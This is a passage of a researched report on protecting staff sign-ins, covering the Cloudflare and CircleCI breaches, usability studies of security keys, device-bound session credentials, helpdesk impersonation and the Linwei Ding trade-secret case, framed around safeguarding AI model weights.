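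A service account is an identity that a program uses, and a service token is a secret the program presents to prove that it may connect. One of the accounts belonged to Smartsheet, an outside application that connected to Cloudflare's bug tracker. Such a program may run when nobody is present to touch a security key, so the company has to accept a credential that doesn't require a touch. If that credential is a fixed secret, a thief who copies it can use it too, even if every employee is required to use a security key. Developers can instead issue programs short-lived workload identities, which at least limit how long a stolen copy is useful.

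Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare left the four credentials unchanged because it mistakenly believed they were unused. That was a poor reason to keep them, because deleting unused credentials would have disrupted nobody, and any disruption would have shown that they were in use.

The intruders, probably working for a state, began probing on 14 November. They went on as follows:

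1. On 15 November they used the service token to pass through Cloudflare's gateway, and the Smartsheet account to enter its bug tracker and internal wiki.
2. The next day they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare withdrew the Smartsheet one.
3. On 22 November they installed software that gave them continuous control of the server running these tools. Over the next day they viewed 120 source code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server.
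4. On 23 November they added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group. This triggered an automatic alert, and Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert.

The last known activity came the following morning. The intruders had been inside the wiki and bug tracker for eight days before that alert.

### What the zero-trust controls stopped

Prince and colleagues compare zero trust to the bulkheads of a ship, which keep a leak in one compartment from sinking the rest. Their account largely supports the comparison. The intruders tried and failed to reach Cloudflare's build system, network configuration and other internal systems. They also failed to get into a server connected to a new data centre in São Paulo, even though Cloudflare had left an access rule there unenforced. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare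 had missed, which makes this account a stronger source than the company's account of October.

The controls gave less protection within the compartment. The gateway admitted the intruders because their token was valid. They opened only 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, but they chose them by searching for words such as "secret" and "token". They read about remote access, ways around the second factor, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

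Cloudflare could not confirm whether the 76 repositories had left its network, so it assumed that they had. Prince and colleagues consider their source code less valuable than that of companies that sell software, and worried mainly about any passwords or security weaknesses the code contained. An AI developer could not take the same view of a server that held model weights, because barriers between systems would protect its other servers but not the weights.

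The four credentials also created work that occupied a large part of Cloudflare's technical staff until 5 January. The company replaced more than 5,000 other credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong.

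## Security keys in other organisations

Google and Cloudflare both got their staff to use security keys, but they employ many engineers and sell security products. University researchers have tested the keys with students and smaller workforces, with more mixed results. Most people could use a key once it was working. Whether they preferred it depended largely on how they had signed in before and on how many of their applications accepted it.

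Some of these studies also tested a more demanding login than Google's. Google's staff typed a password and then touched the key. In a "passwordless" login, the key replaces the password, so users have to give it a PIN or a fingerprint, which most of Google's staff never had to do.

### What staff used before

*You still use the password after all* (Farke, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week study in 2019 of eight employees at tracekey solutions, a small German software company. The employees could sign in to one of the company's web applications with a security key and its PIN, or keep using their passwords. They used the key for only 67 of the 287 logged sign-ins, and one enthusiast accounted for at least 21 of those 67. In 141 cases the browser filled in a saved password, and in the other 79 the employee typed or pasted one.

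Signing in with the key took a click, a PIN and a touch, while a saved password took as little as one click. Employees with several accounts also had to pick one from a list when they used the key. The application signed people out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so they had to repeat these steps often. One employee complained that buying two pairs of shoes would take less time than digging out the key, plugging it in and entering the PIN. But two colleagues who had been copying and pasting their passwords found the key faster.

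The study probably understates how much the staff would have used keys in ordinary work. It took place mainly on a test server, which half of the participants used less than the live one, and some had to change browsers to take part. But the comparison with saved passwords is fair. Google never had to make it, because its staff were giving up passcodes, which are much easier to improve on.

*From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025) describes a comparison closer to Google's. In spring 2024, 34 employees of a medium-sized German IT company spent a week signing in with a password and a passcode, which most generated on a phone. They then used a security key for four weeks, with a PIN for two weeks and a fingerprint for two, in random order.

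| Method | Measured time | Employees' own estimate | Satisfied or extremely satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and passcode | 21.6 seconds | 26.3 seconds | 21% |
| Key with PIN | 19.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 59% |
| Key with fingerprint | 16.5 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 70% |

The measured differences were not statistically significant. Differences this large would occur about 8% of the time even if all three methods were equally fast. But the employees thought the key had roughly halved their sign-in time, because they overestimated how long the old method took by about five seconds and underestimated the new one by about as much.

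This fits Sasse's view that the load people perceive matters more than the time a manager could measure. The average participant signed in with the key about nine times in four weeks, so saving five seconds each time would have saved 45 seconds in total. With the key, participants no longer had to find their phone, unlock it and scroll through a long list of accounts for the right code, which was what had annoyed them about passcodes.

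The result for PINs is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the rise in overall satisfaction was statistically significant for fingerprints but not for PINs. Employees were significantly happier with the speed of both. An organisation that wants more secure keys for its most sensitive work, such as handling model weights, would therefore do better to buy ones with a fingerprint reader.

Fingerprint readers have problems too. Eight participants had trouble getting theirs to recognise them, and one participant's reader failed most of the time. Some people who had switched to fingerprints forgot their PINs and needed help to reset the key. The PIN remains a fallback, so a thief who knows it can use the key without a fingerprint.

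### Setting up a key and living with it

In *A Tale of Two Studies*, Reynolds, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested the setup of security keys separately from their daily use. In *Yubikey Usability Study*, his notes from a talk about the work, Seamons reports that most participants easily set up a key for a Google account, where a wizard guided them. Fewer than half succeeded with Facebook and Windows 10. The device was the same each time, so most of the difficulty must have come from the websites and the operating system.

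In the second study, participants received a key to use in their daily lives. Farke and colleagues list this among several studies in which people had a positive attitude to keys once they were in place. They also cite a two-week trial with 72 participants, reported by Reese, Smith and colleagues in *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods*, as finding that sign-ins got faster as people used their keys more.

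First impressions of security keys can be less favourable. In *Of Two Minds about Two-Factor*, Ciolino, Parkin and Dunphy compared the methods in a laboratory and found that participants typically felt better about codes sent by text message than about security keys. This is hard to reconcile with Google's results unless much of the dislike comes from the awkwardness of starting to use a key.

Participants had even more trouble with setup in Das, Dingman and Camp's *Why Johnny Doesn't Use Two Factor* (2018). They described their thoughts aloud as they tried to register a key, and nobody in the first round managed it without guidance. Some got stuck on a demonstration website, where they repeatedly went through the installation steps without installing anything, according to *Two-Factor Authentication, Usable or Not?* (2018), Black Hat's summary of the team's conference talk.

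The researchers sent Yubico a list of suggestions, and the company made changes. In a second round a year later, the key was much easier to use, but Indiana University, where the team worked, reports that it was unclear whether people were any more willing to use it. Participants in both rounds saw little benefit in the key. They worried more about losing access to their accounts than about someone else getting in, and they still had to type their passwords.

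Better instructions can't do much about that second problem. It is easier for an employer to handle than for a website, because an employer can require staff to use the key even if they don't see the point of it. The key still protects them, because the browser checks the web address whatever the user believes. After four weeks of use at the German IT company, eight participants still did not believe that security keys resist phishing, while six did.

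Much of the evidence on setting up keys is now out of date. The web standard that browsers use for these keys became official only in March 2019, and that year Farke and colleagues had to ask Chrome users to switch to another browser or to a test version. People are also more used to second factors now. *DuoLungo* (2026) analyses nine months of sign-in logs from 2,559 people, mostly students at the University of California, Irvine. It dismisses research from 2017 and 2018 on approving sign-ins by phone as outdated, because second factors were not yet part of people's routines. The same reasoning applies to studies of people using keys for the first time.

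Some of these problems have lasted. For *Why Aren't We Using Passkeys?* (2024), Lassak, Pan and colleagues interviewed 32 security managers and specialists between November 2022 and April 2023. One organisation had needed a lot of help from its IT department to register keys through Microsoft's self-service pages. At the German IT company in 2024, ten participants disliked the operating system's pop-ups, which made them choose the security key from a list at every sign-in, with no way to set a default. The company had no control over them.

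A workplace can help people set up their keys in person, as tracekey did in a one-hour workshop, and it only has to do this once for each person or account. People have to repeat an extra sign-in step every day, so a company choosing between two keys should generally pick the one with the easier sign-in, even if its setup is more awkward.

### Applications that still require a password

The most common complaint at the German IT company, raised by twelve participants, was having to sign in several times a day. This had little to do with the keys. It happened because many of the company's services did not use its central sign-in. Those services did not accept security keys either. Employees had used a password and a passcode everywhere before the trial, but during it, anyone who needed one of these services had to switch between two methods.

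Six people preferred the keys but said they wanted to go back to passwords and passcodes after the study so that every sign-in would work the same way. A partial rollout can thus add effort even for people who like the new device. Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski found that old software that could not be changed accounted for only a small part of the problem. The company could have connected many of the other services but hadn't.

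Old software is a bigger obstacle elsewhere. Eight of the people interviewed by Lassak, Pan and colleagues raised it, giving examples such as warehouse programs and the controllers of industrial machines. Seven of them represented organisations that would have to deploy the keys, and one was an expert who had helped to develop the standard. The people who design the technology may underestimate how much companies depend on programs that are hard to update.

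Eighteen of the interviewees rated 34 possible obstacles as no obstacle (scored 0), a minor one (1) or a major one (2). The impossibility of getting rid of passwords entirely had the highest average score, 1.20, followed by friction for users at 1.18. Incomplete browser support and the lack of a standard procedure for people who lose a key came next, both at 1.06. The scores were modest and the interviewees disagreed widely, so no single obstacle explains why adoption has been slow.

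The interviewees most often talked about rules, including their own companies' security policies. Some policies require two completely separate factors, which a key that replaces the password may not appear to provide. Others set password requirements that a company would have to suspend before it could stop using passwords.

A larger survey of 118 professionals, *Challenges with Passwordless FIDO2 in an Enterprise Setting* (2023), had similar results. According to Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, the problems it found were too little expertise, too few tools, high costs, no standard way to recover an account, and no built-in way to delegate access to a colleague.

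### Lost keys and shared computers

Several tracekey employees feared being locked out if they lost or forgot their key. At the German IT company, only three participants worried about loss or theft, but ten disliked carrying the key between home and the office. One left it behind and could not open the company's intranet. Participants did not want to leave the key in the laptop, because they thought it might break in transit. The tiny keys that most of Google's staff received were designed to stay in the port, which avoids most of these problems.

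Losing a key probably looks less serious in both studies than it would be under a strict rule, because employees had other ways to get in. Passwords still worked at tracekey, and at the German IT company the old method remained technically available and a hotline could quickly restore access. A company that removes those options needs another way to let people back in.

According to the interviews, some organisations improvise when an employee loses a key, sending a one-time code to a designated colleague who reads it out in person or over the phone. Lassak, Pan and colleagues point out that the colleague may be unavailable, that people may be ashamed to admit the loss, and that an attacker could talk the colleague into giving up the code. Giving everyone a second key is simpler. One expert called it trivial, while another thought it acceptable for a company but not for the general public.

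Synced passkeys are another answer to the recovery problem, because the credential survives the loss of a device. Three interviewees thought passkeys solved the problem completely, but two said it remained because passkeys depend on one company's platform. Some also objected that copying the private key between devices gives up the main advantage of hardware, and one called passkeys "essentially a really good password manager".

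Security keys are harder to use with shared accounts and computers, because each key is designed to belong to one person. Four pairs of tracekey employees shared five accounts between them, and one employee had about 40 accounts to scroll through. One interviewee said that Microsoft's Windows Hello for Business allowed only ten people to register on one computer, too few for a busy reception desk. Others said that staff have to pass a credential around at trade fairs and for temporary accounts, and that fingerprint readers don't work in factories where people wear gloves or have dirty hands.

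### What Google had already removed

Google's staff met few of these difficulties, mostly because Google had dealt with them before it blocked passcodes.

| Source of friction | Elsewhere | At Google |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | People needed help, especially where a website explained it badly | Walk-in support desks at every office and a website for registration |
| Applications without support | Staff alternated between keys and passcodes | Specialists converted the most used applications first, then the rest |
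| Lost or forgotten keys | Staff worried about carrying the key and being locked out | Several keys per person, with a tiny one left in the laptop |
| Shared computers and accounts | A personal key did not fit the work | About one key for each of an employee's own computers |
| Daily sign-in | PINs, pop-ups and a shortage of USB ports | A touch, which Google's browser passed straight to the page |

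Google's control of the browser mattered most for daily sign-in, and other companies now get much of that benefit because the major browsers support the keys. These companies can't design the operating system's prompts, but they can choose keys that fit their laptops. The German IT company could have checked its laptops' ports before ordering, since six participants were short of USB ports and others had received keys with the wrong connector.

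Control of the applications is harder to reproduce. Google already had a central sign-in, and a firm without one has to build it first or accept that its employees will use two sign-in methods for years. The support desk is easier to copy, although one interviewee, like Google, found it very difficult to physically distribute keys across a global organisation.

Shared computers are the exception in the table. Google's published results come from staff who mostly had their own computers, so the results are of little use to a hospital ward or a warehouse. They may be more useful to an AI developer, whose engineers usually have their own laptops, as long as those engineers don't share an administrator's account.

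### Volunteers and people with no choice

The tracekey study shows what can happen when keys are optional and the password is one click away. At one organisation interviewed by Lassak, Pan and colleagues, uptake never got above 65% in a year. Its representative blamed mistrust of the employer, which had links to the government, and technical faults that locked some people out during the rollout. At another, a group of employees were "just not using it" and could not be persuaded until the company made security keys mandatory. At a third, acceptance was low at first, but staff grew more satisfied after a few weeks.

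Each of these accounts is one manager's recollection, but they match Cloudflare's experience, where use of the keys rose steeply once a service required them. When the keys are voluntary, a sizeable group seems not to use them, even if most users are content.

The best evidence on whether compulsion makes people dislike a control comes from a mandate that was not mainly about security keys. Colnago, Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *It’s not actually that horrible*, studied Carnegie Mellon University, which required everyone on its payroll to use a second factor by April 2017. Most students could choose whether to use one. People could approve a sign-in on a phone, use a free code-generating token or print a list of codes. The system also accepted security keys, but the university didn't supply them.

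An announcement in the university's computing news had little effect. Enrolment rose substantially after an email from the provost about three months later. By the deadline, about 75% of faculty and staff had enrolled, compared with about 20% of students. Three months after the deadline, roughly half of the students had enrolled.

Colnago and colleagues surveyed people shortly before the deadline (1,251 responses) and again three months after it (796 responses). Users found the second factor annoying but fairly easy to use. Those who had been forced to adopt it were somewhat more negative than those who had chosen to, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected.

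The surveys may make the mandate look more popular than it was. Only about 13% of the people invited replied, including hardly any who had not enrolled, so the people most opposed to the mandate may be missing from the results. The rule was also much less demanding than one that requires a touch of the key for every sensitive action. Most systems remembered a user for eight hours, and people could choose to have a device remembered for 30 days.

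Colnago and colleagues also review earlier work on mandates. Researchers who interviewed companies that used a second factor found little evidence that users pushed back, particularly once it became compulsory, although officials had feared an outcry. Resentment was stronger at an academic institution that replaced its tokens with an app on employees' own phones, largely because people objected to using a personal device for work. Employers can avoid this objection by handing out security keys.

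None of this evidence comes from an experiment that assigned some employees to a mandate and let others choose, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Requiring people to use the control greatly increased how many did and made a smaller difference to how they felt about it, at least where the control was easy enough that most would have tolerated it anyway.

### Workarounds that nobody counted

None of these studies set out to observe workarounds, but a few of the researchers came across behaviour that would qualify, or nearly so.

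At tracekey, some employees kept the passwords for shared accounts in a collaboration program and pasted them in from there. Farke and colleagues do not discuss whether the company approved. The sharing appears in the logs only as accounts with two owners. The researchers could not tell which owner had signed in, and someone investigating a theft would not be able to either.

To save effort, some employees at the German IT company generated passcodes in a password manager, which filled them in automatically, instead of using a phone. The company encouraged phone apps but does not seem to have banned this. One participant noted that anyone who keeps the password and the code generator in the same place really has only one factor. A hardware key prevents this workaround.

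The researchers' method also made it hard to learn about workarounds. At the German IT company, a colleague who knew each person's name conducted the interviews, then removed the names before sharing the results. An employee who had found a way round a company rule had little reason to mention it in such an interview.

People also misremember what they do, even when they have no reason to hide it. In the second Carnegie Mellon survey, 47% of respondents said they dealt with the second factor a few times a month or less. In the university's logs, which covered all users over roughly the same period, 54% averaged more than one sign-in attempt a day.

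## CircleCI and the limits of a secure sign-in

A security key protects the sign-in but not the session token that the browser holds afterwards. The attackers who entered Cloudflare's Okta account used a token they had found in a support ticket. In December 2022 another attacker stole one from the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests software for other companies. CircleCI's customers store credentials for their other systems with it, so the theft put those systems at risk too.

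### From one laptop to the customers' keys

In its incident report, CircleCI (2023) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Malware infects the engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software misses it |
| 19 December | The attacker starts exploring CircleCI's systems |
| 22 December | The attacker copies customers' tokens and keys, the last known activity |
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious activity involving its GitHub credentials |
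| 4 January 2023 | CircleCI identifies the way in and shuts off the engineer's access |

The malware stole the token for a session that the engineer had opened with a valid second factor. The attacker used the token from another location to impersonate the engineer. Because the engineer's regular duties included generating access tokens for production, the attacker could then reach some of CircleCI's production systems. CircleCI had encrypted the stolen data on disk, but the attacker also extracted the encryption keys from a running program.

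CircleCI describes the session as "2FA-backed" but never names the second factor. The theft would have worked whether that factor was a passcode or a security key, so the breach is not evidence that either is better than the other.

Two hours after closing the engineer's account, CircleCI took production access away from nearly all its employees, though it had no evidence that any of their accounts or devices had been compromised. It spent the next three days replacing customers' tokens and asked every customer to replace the secrets they had stored with it. When it published its report, on 13 January according to PortSwigger's *How the build pipeline was compromised*, fewer than five customers had reported intruders in their other systems. CircleCI could not count any other break-ins, because a thief would use the stolen keys on systems it can't see.

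CircleCI then limited production access to a very small group and made them prove their identity again before using it. It also planned to trust sessions less, replace credentials more often and make permissions short-lived. It called the incident "a systems failure" and, like Cloudflare, did not blame the employee who was deceived.

### Duplicating a session or riding it

In their 2016 paper on security keys, Lang and colleagues assumed that malware on a laptop could steal any password or cookie stored there. (A cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores for a website, and it usually holds the session token.) They distinguished two attacks that could follow. In session duplication, the attacker steals credentials that let him use the account from any computer, at any time until they stop working. In session riding, he can act only through the victim's computer while she is using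 it.

The CircleCI attacker duplicated an employee's session by stealing its cookie. Duplication is usually better for an attacker than using the session from the victim's laptop, because he can work at his own pace on a machine that the victim's employer doesn't monitor. Google pointed out in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* that stolen cookies keep working even after someone finds and removes the malware. An attacker who uses the session from the victim's laptop has to stay on it, where security software has more chances to detect him.

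The usual controls affect the two attacks differently:

| Control | Against duplication | Against riding |
|---|---|---|
| Security key at sign-in | Stops a new sign-in with a stolen password, but not the use of a copied token | No effect once the session is open |
| Device certificate, with its private key in a chip | Stops a copied token on any other machine, if the gateway checks the certificate | No effect, unless someone notices the malware and lowers the laptop's trust tier |
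| Short session | Limits how long a copied token works | Little effect while the malware remains |
| Fresh touch for a sensitive action | Stops that action, since the thief doesn't have the key | Limits the attacker to one action per touch |

Lang and colleagues claimed that security keys make both attacks much more difficult. Their claim is fair if the attacker has only a password. If the attacker has copied a token, it holds only when the site requires the key again, and many sites don't do so for hours or days.

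A gateway that checked device certificates, as Google's does, would probably have refused the CircleCI attacker's computer. The attacker could still have sent requests through the engineer's laptop, which would have presented the right certificate. Requiring a fresh touch of the security key before generating a production token would have made this harder, because the malware would have had to wait for the engineer to touch the key.

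None of these controls does much against an employee with legitimate access who decides to steal.

### Tying the session to a chip in the laptop

Device certificates work well for applications behind a company's own gateway, but staff also use outside services that don't check them. Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a system that Google is building into Chrome, gives any website a way to detect that someone has moved a session to another computer. It works as follows:

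1. The user signs in, and the site asks the browser to start a bound session.
2. A security chip in the laptop creates a key pair for that session. The browser sends the public key to the site, while the private key stays protected by the chip.
3. The site issues a cookie that soon expires, after ten minutes in the example in Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, a guide for developers.
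4. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request and asks the site for a new one. The site replies with a challenge, and the chip signs it.
5. The site checks the signature, issues a fresh cookie, and the held request goes through.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it for at most ten minutes. His computer can't sign the next challenge, so the site doesn't renew the cookie.

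The user doesn't have to do anything. In tests described in the World Wide Web Consortium's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*, a typical chip took 200 milliseconds to sign. Renewing the cookie every ten minutes through an eight-hour day would take 48 signatures, or about ten seconds of signing, and the browser can do some of it before the user needs the cookie.

An earlier proposal, Token Binding, attached credentials to the encrypted connection. That was awkward for large websites, where the machines that handle encryption are often far removed from the software that handles sign-ins. With DBSC, a site adds one address for registering sessions and another for renewing them, and the rest of its software reads cookies as before. As in Google's migration to BeyondCorp, service owners do the work instead of users.

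DBSC is meant to stop an attacker from copying a session to another computer. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the first public draft of the standard, says that malware still on the laptop can probably get the chip to sign for it. The draft also gives a site no guarantee about the state of the device. If the malware is already there when the session starts, it can register a key that the attacker controls, and the site will then accept the attacker's computer as the one the session belongs to.

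The session stolen from CircleCI was a single sign-on session, and single sign-on adds a further difficulty. An employee signs in once to a central service, which then confirms her identity to each application, often without asking her for anything. Malware with brief access to her laptop can imitate that exchange and open a new session at an application, bound to a key that the attacker can take away. W3C's solution is for the application to use the same key as the central service, a key the chip created before the infection. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) listed this among the features that Google was still developing in April.

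### How far device-bound sessions have spread

By autumn 2026 the protection was in use, but its coverage was incomplete. Google made it generally available in Chrome on Windows in May and turned it on for all personal and business Google accounts, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Administrators can't turn it off.

Mac support began with Chrome 147, but Google is extending it gradually. Security researcher Scott Helme found that his Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had disabled the part of Chrome that creates the keys. His browser received the site's offer of a bound session and dropped it without an error message, he explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. As of August 2026, the makers of Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, which share much of Chrome's code, had announced no timetable,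 Clubic reported in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*.

Websites have to support the system too. Helme's company, Report URI, which collects security reports from websites, has offered it at every login since 1 September. In *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026), he wrote that he believed this was one of the first full deployments outside Google. The rollout took just under four months from the first code, and three weeks later 67.7% of active sessions were bound to a device. Most of the company's users are developers and security professionals, so the share could differ considerably elsewhere.

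The other 32.3% of sessions kept using ordinary cookies. This fallback makes the system easy to introduce but leaves those users as exposed as before. An employer that controls its staff's laptops and browsers could instead refuse any session without a binding, at least for its most sensitive applications.

There is little evidence yet of how much theft the system prevents. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction for the sessions that Google protected, but they give no figure. Thieves may also have moved to unprotected sessions, in which case users as a whole benefited less than the reduction suggests.

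### What shorter sessions cost

A company that can't bind its sessions to devices can shorten the sessions instead. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and signs in with a password, a security key and a fingerprint. Signing in this way took 16.5 seconds on average in the study at the German IT company. Malware copies her session token once, at a random moment in the session, and somebody then removes the malware. On average, the copied token will work for half the length of the session.

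| Arrangement | Sign-ins per day | Time spent signing in | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hour session | 1 | 17 seconds | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| 1-hour session | 8 | 2 minutes 12 seconds | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 12-hour session bound to the laptop, with a ten-minute cookie | 1 | 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The one-hour session cuts the exposure to a twelfth but makes her sign in eight times as often, which adds about seven hours over 220 working days. The interruptions probably bother her more than the lost time, because they come in the middle of her work. A company that requires a touch every hour also loses much of the time and attention that security keys save.

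Frequent prompts may also make the touch less protective. An engineer who touches her key eight times a day for no visible reason will probably not question a ninth prompt, and malware that needs her touch will not have to wait as long for it.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of short sessions because malware often stays on a device. CircleCI's attacker began exploring three days after the infection. With one-hour sessions, a token copied on the first day would have expired by then, but malware still on the laptop could have copied a newer one. CircleCI gives neither the session length nor the date when the attacker took the token, so outsiders can't tell whether a shorter session would have helped. Even an hour is a long time for an attacker who knows what he wants, and one after model weights might need only enough time to start a single transfer.

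For these reasons, it seems better to require a touch of the security key when an engineer does something dangerous than to require one every hour. If the CircleCI engineer generated production tokens twice a day, two touches a day would have protected that step against a copied session, and the engineer could have seen why they were needed.

### Getting in through the helpdesk

All this assumes that the attacker has to deal with the employee's existing credentials, but he may be able to obtain new ones. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists the need to revoke and reissue lost devices among the drawbacks of hardware passcode tokens, and security keys have the same drawback. Someone at the company must be able to restore access for an employee who has lost her key, and an attacker can claim to be that employee.

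Clorox, an American maker of household products, says this happened to it in August 2023. It had outsourced its helpdesk to Cognizant, an IT company. In a lawsuit filed in July 2025, Clorox alleged that Cognizant's staff reset a password and the second factor for a caller who posed as an employee and never proved who he was. Clorox quoted from recordings of the calls and put its losses at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it to provide a narrow set of helpdesk services, not to manage cybersecurity, and that it had performed those services reasonably.

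A security key would not have helped if the helpdesk could remove it from the account on request. Short or device-bound sessions would not have helped either, because the caller would have opened a new session. He would still have needed a company-managed laptop to pass a device check like BeyondCorp's, so that check might have stopped him unless the helpdesk would enrol a laptop for him too.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the same method in a joint advisory on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that some researchers call 0ktapus. According to the July 2025 version, members of the group pose as employees and persuade helpdesk staff to reset passwords and move the second factor to a device the group controls. CISA recommends phishing-resistant sign-in. In separate guidance from December 2024 for people whom foreign spies may target, it also advises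 turning off text-message codes once a stronger method is in place, because the codes would otherwise remain a weak fallback.

The advice on fallbacks can be hard to carry out, because the helpdesk often uses the weak method to let locked-out employees back in. A spare key removes most of that need, because an employee can use it to register a replacement herself. The site should require a touch of the spare before it accepts the new key. Otherwise an attacker with a copied session could register a key of his own and keep his access after the session ends.

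If she has lost both, the company can reasonably make recovery slow. She might have to spend an hour proving her identity in person once every few years. She would lose far more time to one-hour sessions, about seven hours a year, and shorter sessions don't affect the attack that the in-person check protects against. She may need the check on the morning of a deadline, so helpdesk staff should have no power to waive it, however sympathetic the caller.

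### A flaw in the keys themselves

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed that the private key could be extracted from some security keys. The attack, called EUCLEAK, exploits a flaw in software that Infineon supplied for its security chips. It affected Yubico's YubiKey 5 and Security Key models with firmware older than 5.7.0.

An attacker who recovers an account's private key can make a copy of the device that works for that account. To recover the key, the attacker needs physical possession of the device, specialised equipment and knowledge of the accounts to be entered. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10. NinjaLab advised that signing in with an affected key was still safer than signing in without one.

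For most companies that advice is enough, since an attacker would spend less on phoning the helpdesk than on copying a key in a laboratory. A developer guarding model weights might reasonably replace the affected keys of the few people with privileged access, because a spy could borrow a key, copy it and return it before its owner noticed. The sign-in counter might reveal the copy, but only after the spy had used it.

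## Linwei Ding's theft of Google's AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his own access and work laptop, whereas the attackers at Twilio, Cloudflare and CircleCI had to pose as somebody else. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account, and Google did not discover those uploads until late December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

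Ding didn't have to defeat Google's BeyondCorp system or its security keys, because his job gave him access to the files he stole. The case is weak evidence of whether staff will put up with strict controls, since he wasn't trying to get his work done faster. He took documents about chips, machines and the software that runs them, not model weights. He also had access to confidential information about the AI models on those machines, but the court documents don't show whether he could have copied any weights.

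### Nineteen months before Google found the uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). It alleges that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, and that he first copied their contents into new files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

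About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, began emailing Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors there for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023, he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either company.

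The rest of the prosecutors' account mostly concerns a few weeks at the end of 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Ding pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December | Still in China, he uploads more files from Google's network to a second personal account |
| 4, 6 and 8 December | Another employee scans his badge at his office in the United States |
| 8 December | Google has detected the new upload, and an investigator questions him |
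| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | He resigns |
| 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing pitch, cuts off his access, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |

Ding told the investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work at Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy and did not mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier.

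Ding still had the files. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, after he had signed the statement. Prosecutors describe no search of his earlier activity before 29 December. An earlier search could not have recovered files that had left Google's network months before, but Google would have learned while he still worked there that his statement was false.

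### What the jury found and what the judge overturned

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets and mentioned more than 500 files. The 2025 version raised the number of files to more than 1,000 and divided the secrets into seven categories, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

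Press figures for the size of the theft vary widely, partly because some count pages and others count files. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial focused on the 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). His lawyers had mainly disputed whether the documents were trade secrets and what he meant to do with them. They pointed out that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

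A document counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so Google's security was an issue at the trial. The defence said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in public patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury evidently thought Google had done enough to meet the legal test. The measures could still have been inadequate against a determined employee, and the jury did not have to decide how well any one of them worked. It also did not have to decide who scanned Ding's badge, because the scan was not part of any offence charged.

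Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that, at the time of the uploads, Ding had intended or known that the Chinese government would benefit. Prosecutors had relied heavily on Ding's dealings in the autumn of 2023, months after those uploads ended.

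On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he also received two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding was appealing in October 2026, when the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

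### What each control could have detected

Prosecutors listed Google's protections in the indictment to show that they were reasonable. The list does not name BeyondCorp or security keys, or explain how each protection responded to Ding, but it is detailed enough to compare with what he did.

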